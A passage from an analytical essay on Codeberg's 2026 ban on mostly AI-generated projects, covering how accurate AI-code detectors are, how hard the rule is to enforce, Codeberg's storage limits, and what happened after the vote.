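A higher threshold would at least make the rule easier to follow. The 90% cut-off that Deng and colleagues used in their security audit would clearly allow the booking system, and developers like Ronacher, who can't put a percentage on their own share, would usually know whether their projects were allowed.

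### How well detectors work

Developers who use AI don't always say so, and software can't reliably detect the code it wrote. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on code by people and by four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and set it to wrongly flag about 1% of human files. One version, which judges eight lines at a time, caught only 22% of the files in which AI had written 40% to 60% of the lines, the range where a rule about "mostly" is hardest to apply. It caught 48% of mixed files in which AI had written at least 80% of the lines, and its scores imply that it caught roughly three quarters or more of the files that a model had written entirely from a specification.

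False alarms were rare for whole files. The versions wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. The eight-line version flagged 0.72% overall but 3.5% of files written in Dart. A typical handwritten project with 200 files would have one or two flagged files, so a moderator couldn't treat a single flag as proof.

The bigger problem for Codeberg is that a flag means AI probably wrote some of the code in a file, not that it wrote most of it. To judge whether a project is mostly AI-generated, a moderator would have to count generated lines, and the detector is much less accurate on lines than on whole files. It wrongly flagged 17% of the lines in the pre-2022 files. In files where a model had filled gaps in human code, it found only 55% of the generated lines. If those rates held for a project that was 60% generated in this way, the detector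 would report about 40%, and the project would pass.

Xu and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound, so a host should expect worse. In *AICD Bench* (2026), Orel, Azizov and colleagues used a harder test with 77 models and nine programming languages. Half of the test came from sources that the detectors hadn't seen in training. The best detector they trained for the task misclassified 23% of human code. When an LLM had completed or rewritten human code, the detector labelled the result as fully AI-generated 58% of the time. Moderators who relied on it could remove projects that the clause allows.

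Detectors also go out of date as models change. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) found that two dedicated tools labelled almost every sample as AI-generated, including those written by people. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, did much better when asked who had written the code. It was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which AI tool had produced the samples. But the test used only 18 programming problems, and the generated samples came from older tools such as Code Llama and an early ChatGPT.

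People can still recognise careless cases. In *Codeberg new LLM policy*, a thread on a forum for Zig programmers, one user described generated pull requests with emoji-filled commit messages and absurd claims about what they improved. Those signs are easy to remove, and less obvious ones may be too. Xu and colleagues' detector caught 47% of AI-involved files, but only 21% in another version that left comments out of the score. A developer who deletes the model's comments may therefore have a good chance of going undetected.

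The ban is easiest to enforce against honest developers, because commits signed by an AI tool give moderators clear evidence. If a developer removes the signatures, moderators have to guess. If honest developers respond by hiding their use of AI, other users won't know which parts of a project may have no copyright owner and which need an extra security check, so the rule would make both problems named in the clause harder to deal with.

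### The case for a rough rule

The best defence of the clause is that volunteers need a rule they can use. Codeberg can't assess the copyright, security and community of more than 300,000 repositories one by one. Codeberg says even the people who run its main social media account are active there for only a few hours a week. Moderators also have other work to do. One Zig forum user estimated, without giving a source, that casinos, spammers and advertisers create 50% to 75% of the site's new accounts each day.

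On this view, a mostly generated codebase is a warning sign, and moderators use their judgement to handle the exceptions. If such projects tend to be large, unreviewed and soon abandoned, as SourceHut's experience suggests, the sign is useful even though it is sometimes wrong.

Codeberg already relies on judgement when it applies other rules. In its FAQ, it admits that its rule on private repositories is "not the most precise" and says it mostly evaluates them case by case. It also tolerates some public projects with unsuitable licences, for example where the problem goes back decades. However, the rule on private content gives users a figure of 100 MB to plan around, while the ban on "mostly" AI-generated code gives no figure.

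The clause may also work without much enforcement. A Codeberg member on the Zig forum valued it as a signal that the site could ban mostly vibe-coded projects at any time. Another user expected the policy alone to keep most of them away. In *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement*, Maganti (2026) found the ban unsurprising because Codeberg had always presented itself as a mission-driven alternative to GitHub. Many who objected had wanted a universal replacement for GitHub, and a clear rule at least makes clear to them that Codeberg isn't one.

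As a signal, the clause works best on people who read the terms and care about following them, and they are probably more likely than average to review their code. People who upload an AI agent's work without reviewing it may not have read the terms. The clause could therefore drive away careful developers while some careless ones stay.

Users also can't rely on moderators' discretion, because Codeberg calls the guidelines early and informal and could rewrite them without a vote. A developer choosing where to host a long-term project has to consider what the Terms allow moderators to do, however reasonable the current moderators may be. Codeberg could solve much of this by putting the exceptions into the Terms. Volunteers would still have a simple rule to apply, and developers whose projects qualified for an exception could cite it.

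### What the clause adds to existing limits

Codeberg could act against large "ghost projects" before the vote. In its FAQ, it asks developers to request permission before using more than 750 MiB of Git storage, more than 1.5 GiB of packages, attachments and other large files, or a lot of CI/CD. It reviews larger projects and may refuse service if it considers their use unreasonable or if they slow the site down for others. Developers must also apply to use Woodpecker, its hosted CI/CD service, and to keep more than 100 repositories.

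Codeberg introduced default storage limits to help prevent abuse and leave more room for free software. These limits fit the complaint about ghost projects better than the AI clause does, because they apply equally to wasteful handwritten projects. At 40 characters a line, 750 MiB would hold nearly 20 million lines of uncompressed code, so a small team that reaches the limit has probably stored something other than source code.

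The clause covers projects that stay below the limits, but it is unlikely to save much money on them. Each costs at most a few euros in disk space, and Codeberg says it will probably tolerate the small ones.

The clause may also spare moderators an argument about what counts as unreasonable use. One Zig forum user thought its whole purpose was to give Codeberg a reason to remove a project that causes trouble. The clause would save time when a project openly credits an AI agent with everything. It might not in a disputed case, because Codeberg can prove how many gigabytes a project uses much more easily than who wrote the code.

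The clause adds more on licensing and security, because it lets Codeberg refuse a project before anyone has found copied code or a dangerous flaw in it. Codeberg would deal with those risks more directly if it used an upload form to ask developers which parts were generated, whether they had scanned for copied code and whether a person had reviewed the project. It could then remove a project if the answers were false or the developer ignored a credible report. People can lie on such a form, but they can also lie about whether their project is mostly generated. The form would at least give honest developers a way to stay and give anyone who reuses their code some useful information.

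Checking reports would still take volunteers' time, and scans flag harmless matches. Those are fair reasons to keep the form short and act only on serious complaints, but weaker reasons for a ban that requires moderators to judge authorship.

The storage limits and the guidelines together make the clause's practical role fairly narrow. It matters most for projects that are too active to count as small experiments, stay within the storage limits and have no community yet. The typical case is a lone developer who uses an agent every day to build a serious program. Codeberg's guidelines give that developer little assurance, even if the program is well reviewed and cheap to host.

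### What happened after the vote

By early December 2026, no removal under the clause appears to have become public, which fits Codeberg's promise in July that there would be no immediate mass deletion. Some removals may have gone unreported, since moderators may act quietly and developers may leave when asked. There is also no sign that Codeberg has changed the clause or explained "mostly" in more detail. The July announcement was still the newest post on its blog in late October.

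Some critics said they would leave or that they regretted moving to the site, but nobody has published figures on departures. Other projects kept arriving. On 14 September, Graser (2026) announced in *MovingPandas is moving to Codeberg* that she would move her remaining GitHub projects over the following weeks, including MovingPandas, a Python library for analysing movement data. She had tested Codeberg for more than a year and was happy with it, while GitHub's performance had declined further.

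Haskell programmers also set up a shared space for their projects on Codeberg, and GHCup, a tool for installing Haskell, moved there. The announcement, *Haskell on Codeberg*, warned that the site's policies on LLMs and cryptocurrency made it unsuitable for some projects. The clause works as a signal here, because developers learn about the rule before they move and can choose another host. The ban didn't stop these projects from joining, but their moves don't show how many others stayed away because of it.

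Codeberg's most visible trouble that autumn was the suspension of its main domain, and there is no sign that this had anything to do with the AI clause. On 18 November, Codeberg (2026) reported that codeberg.org was unreachable and had vanished from its account with the registrar NameSilo. According to OpenNET's *Домен Git-хостинга Codeberg заблокирован регистратором* (2026), the registrar had suspended the domain, which Codeberg had paid for until July 2028, and later restored it. The report listed Gentoo, Zig and Guix among the well-known projects using Codeberg at the time, four months after the vote.
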